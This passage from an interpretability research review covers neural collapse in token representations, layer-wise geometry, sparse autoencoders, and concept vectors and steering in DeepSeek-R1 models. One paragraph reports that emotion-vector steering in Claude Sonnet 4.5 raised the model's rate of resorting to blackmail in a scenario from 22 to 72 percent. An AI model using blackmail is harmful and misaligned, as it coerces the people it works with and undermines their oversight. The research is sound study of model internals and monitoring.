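Measures of neural collapse could help diagnose how a model represents individual words. Wu and Papyan suggest that the number and density of clusters among a token's context vectors might reflect its meanings, and that the angles between class means might show which words are interchangeable. They illustrate these ideas with homonyms and first names in one TinyStories model.

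Homonyms have shorter class means on average, but length does not identify them reliably. The class mean for "wave" had a length of 44, but the one for "match" had a length of 115, compared with an average of 107 for all tokens. Without the spread of lengths among ordinary words, we cannot tell how unusual 44 is.

Wu and Papyan measured how much the context vectors of each of 38 first names vary relative to the name's distance from other tokens. Most names had about half the average value for all tokens, and only "Anna" and "Tim" came close to that average. The class means of names had slightly negative cosines with those of other tokens, between -0.005 and -0.008, compared with an average of 0.0005. Wu and Papyan suggest that names are distinct from one another and rarely appear in the same contexts as other words.

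The choice of tokens makes another explanation likely. These models use GPT-2's vocabulary, which has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. The token numbers Wu and Papyan list appear to belong to the versions without a space, which occur mainly at the start of a line, after a quotation mark or inside longer words. The contexts of "John" may therefore be similar because they all end in a quotation mark or a line break, and "ring" may often be the end of a longer word rather than the word for a piece of jewellery.

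A usable diagnostic would need a comparison with tokens of similar frequency and position, and a test on homonyms that weren't used to choose the threshold. Wu and Papyan's analysis, which they call rudimentary, includes neither.

### The last layer and the layers before it

Most of the theory concerns the last layer, but most of the tools above operate on earlier layers. Muchane and colleagues used layer 20 of 26, and Kozlowski and Boutyline used vectors from 30 to 50 percent of the way through their models. The tools' success or failure at those layers therefore neither confirms nor refutes a theory of the last layer.

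The geometry can differ between layers. In experiments with artificial languages, Zhao and colleagues found that arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, while semantic structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. A model whose last layer has collapsed may therefore still represent the similarity between "dog" and "trout" in earlier layers.

Abrahao found that categories also account for only a small share of the variance, but they could still matter a lot for predictions. If word vectors differ mostly along one direction, a small movement of the context vector in that direction can change the next word even when larger movements in other directions do not.

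The choice of distance measure can determine which features sparse autoencoders find, because they minimise squared distance and so gain little from a feature with a small share of the variance. When Muchane and colleagues applied their method to Gemma's raw word vectors, they saw no coherent meaning in the features. After whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, many of the features had a coherent meaning.

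### What a model has absorbed and what it uses

Word statistics alone can produce a tree of concepts in a model's representations, so finding one shows what the model has learned, but not necessarily what it uses to compute an answer. Mathematics is a good domain for telling these apart because its concepts have exact definitions. For example, abelian groups are a proper subset of groups.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts. Each vector is the average of a model's internal vectors over texts about one concept, minus the average over all concepts. The main models were two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Concepts that are close in the hierarchy of definitions had similar vectors, but the vectors hardly reflected the direction of the hierarchy. For example,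 a text about abelian groups should also count as a text about groups, while the reverse need not hold. The expected direction was stronger in 54 to 59 percent of pairs, which was not clearly different from chance.

Gangloff repeated every measurement with vectors computed only from the words in the same texts. These vectors reflected closeness as well as the model's did. After Gangloff removed the part of the model's vectors that word statistics could predict, what remained did not reflect closeness at all. So this geometry contains no information about the hierarchy beyond what is in the vocabulary of the texts.

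Language models can represent structure that a simple average over texts misses. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on the models' internal vectors to distinguish true statements from near misses, such as the claim that a certain non-abelian group is abelian. Even for kinds of structure absent from the classifier's training data, it ranked a true statement above a near miss 85 percent of the time in the smaller model and 98 percent in the larger one. A classifier based on word counts did no better than 58 percent.

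Steering with these vectors also shows why one should measure success in the output. When Gangloff inserted a single sentence about a concept into a text, the text's score on that concept's vector rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and a second language model, used as a judge, detected the difference. Steering raised the score more, by 0.21, but the judge detected no change. If one adds a vector to a model's internal state and then measures along the same vector, steering can appear to work even when a reader would see no effect in the text.

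A direction can be useful for monitoring or steering a model whatever its origin, even if nobody knows how the training text produced it. Emotion vectors support this claim. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues computed 171 of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging in much the same way, and that steering with them changed the model's behaviour. According to Gangloff, a small amount of steering in one scenario raised the rate at which the model resorted to blackmail from 22 to 72 percent.

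Gangloff's comparison of emotions with mathematics suggests a way to tell in advance which directions will steer. For any word, one can compute the direction at a middle layer that most increases its logit. This is roughly

$$J^\top w_z,$$

where $w_z$ is the word vector from the last layer and J describes how a small change at the middle layer affects the final context vector. The cosine between an emotion's vector and this direction for its name averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts, the typical value was 0.01 to 0.02. A cosine of 0.01 means that a concept vector needs a hundred times the strength to promote the word as much, and the text becomes incoherent long before that.

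Across 48 mathematical concepts, those with larger cosines also promoted their own names more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models. The ten with the largest cosines promoted their names far better than the rest, and in the smaller model they did so at least as well as emotion vectors did.
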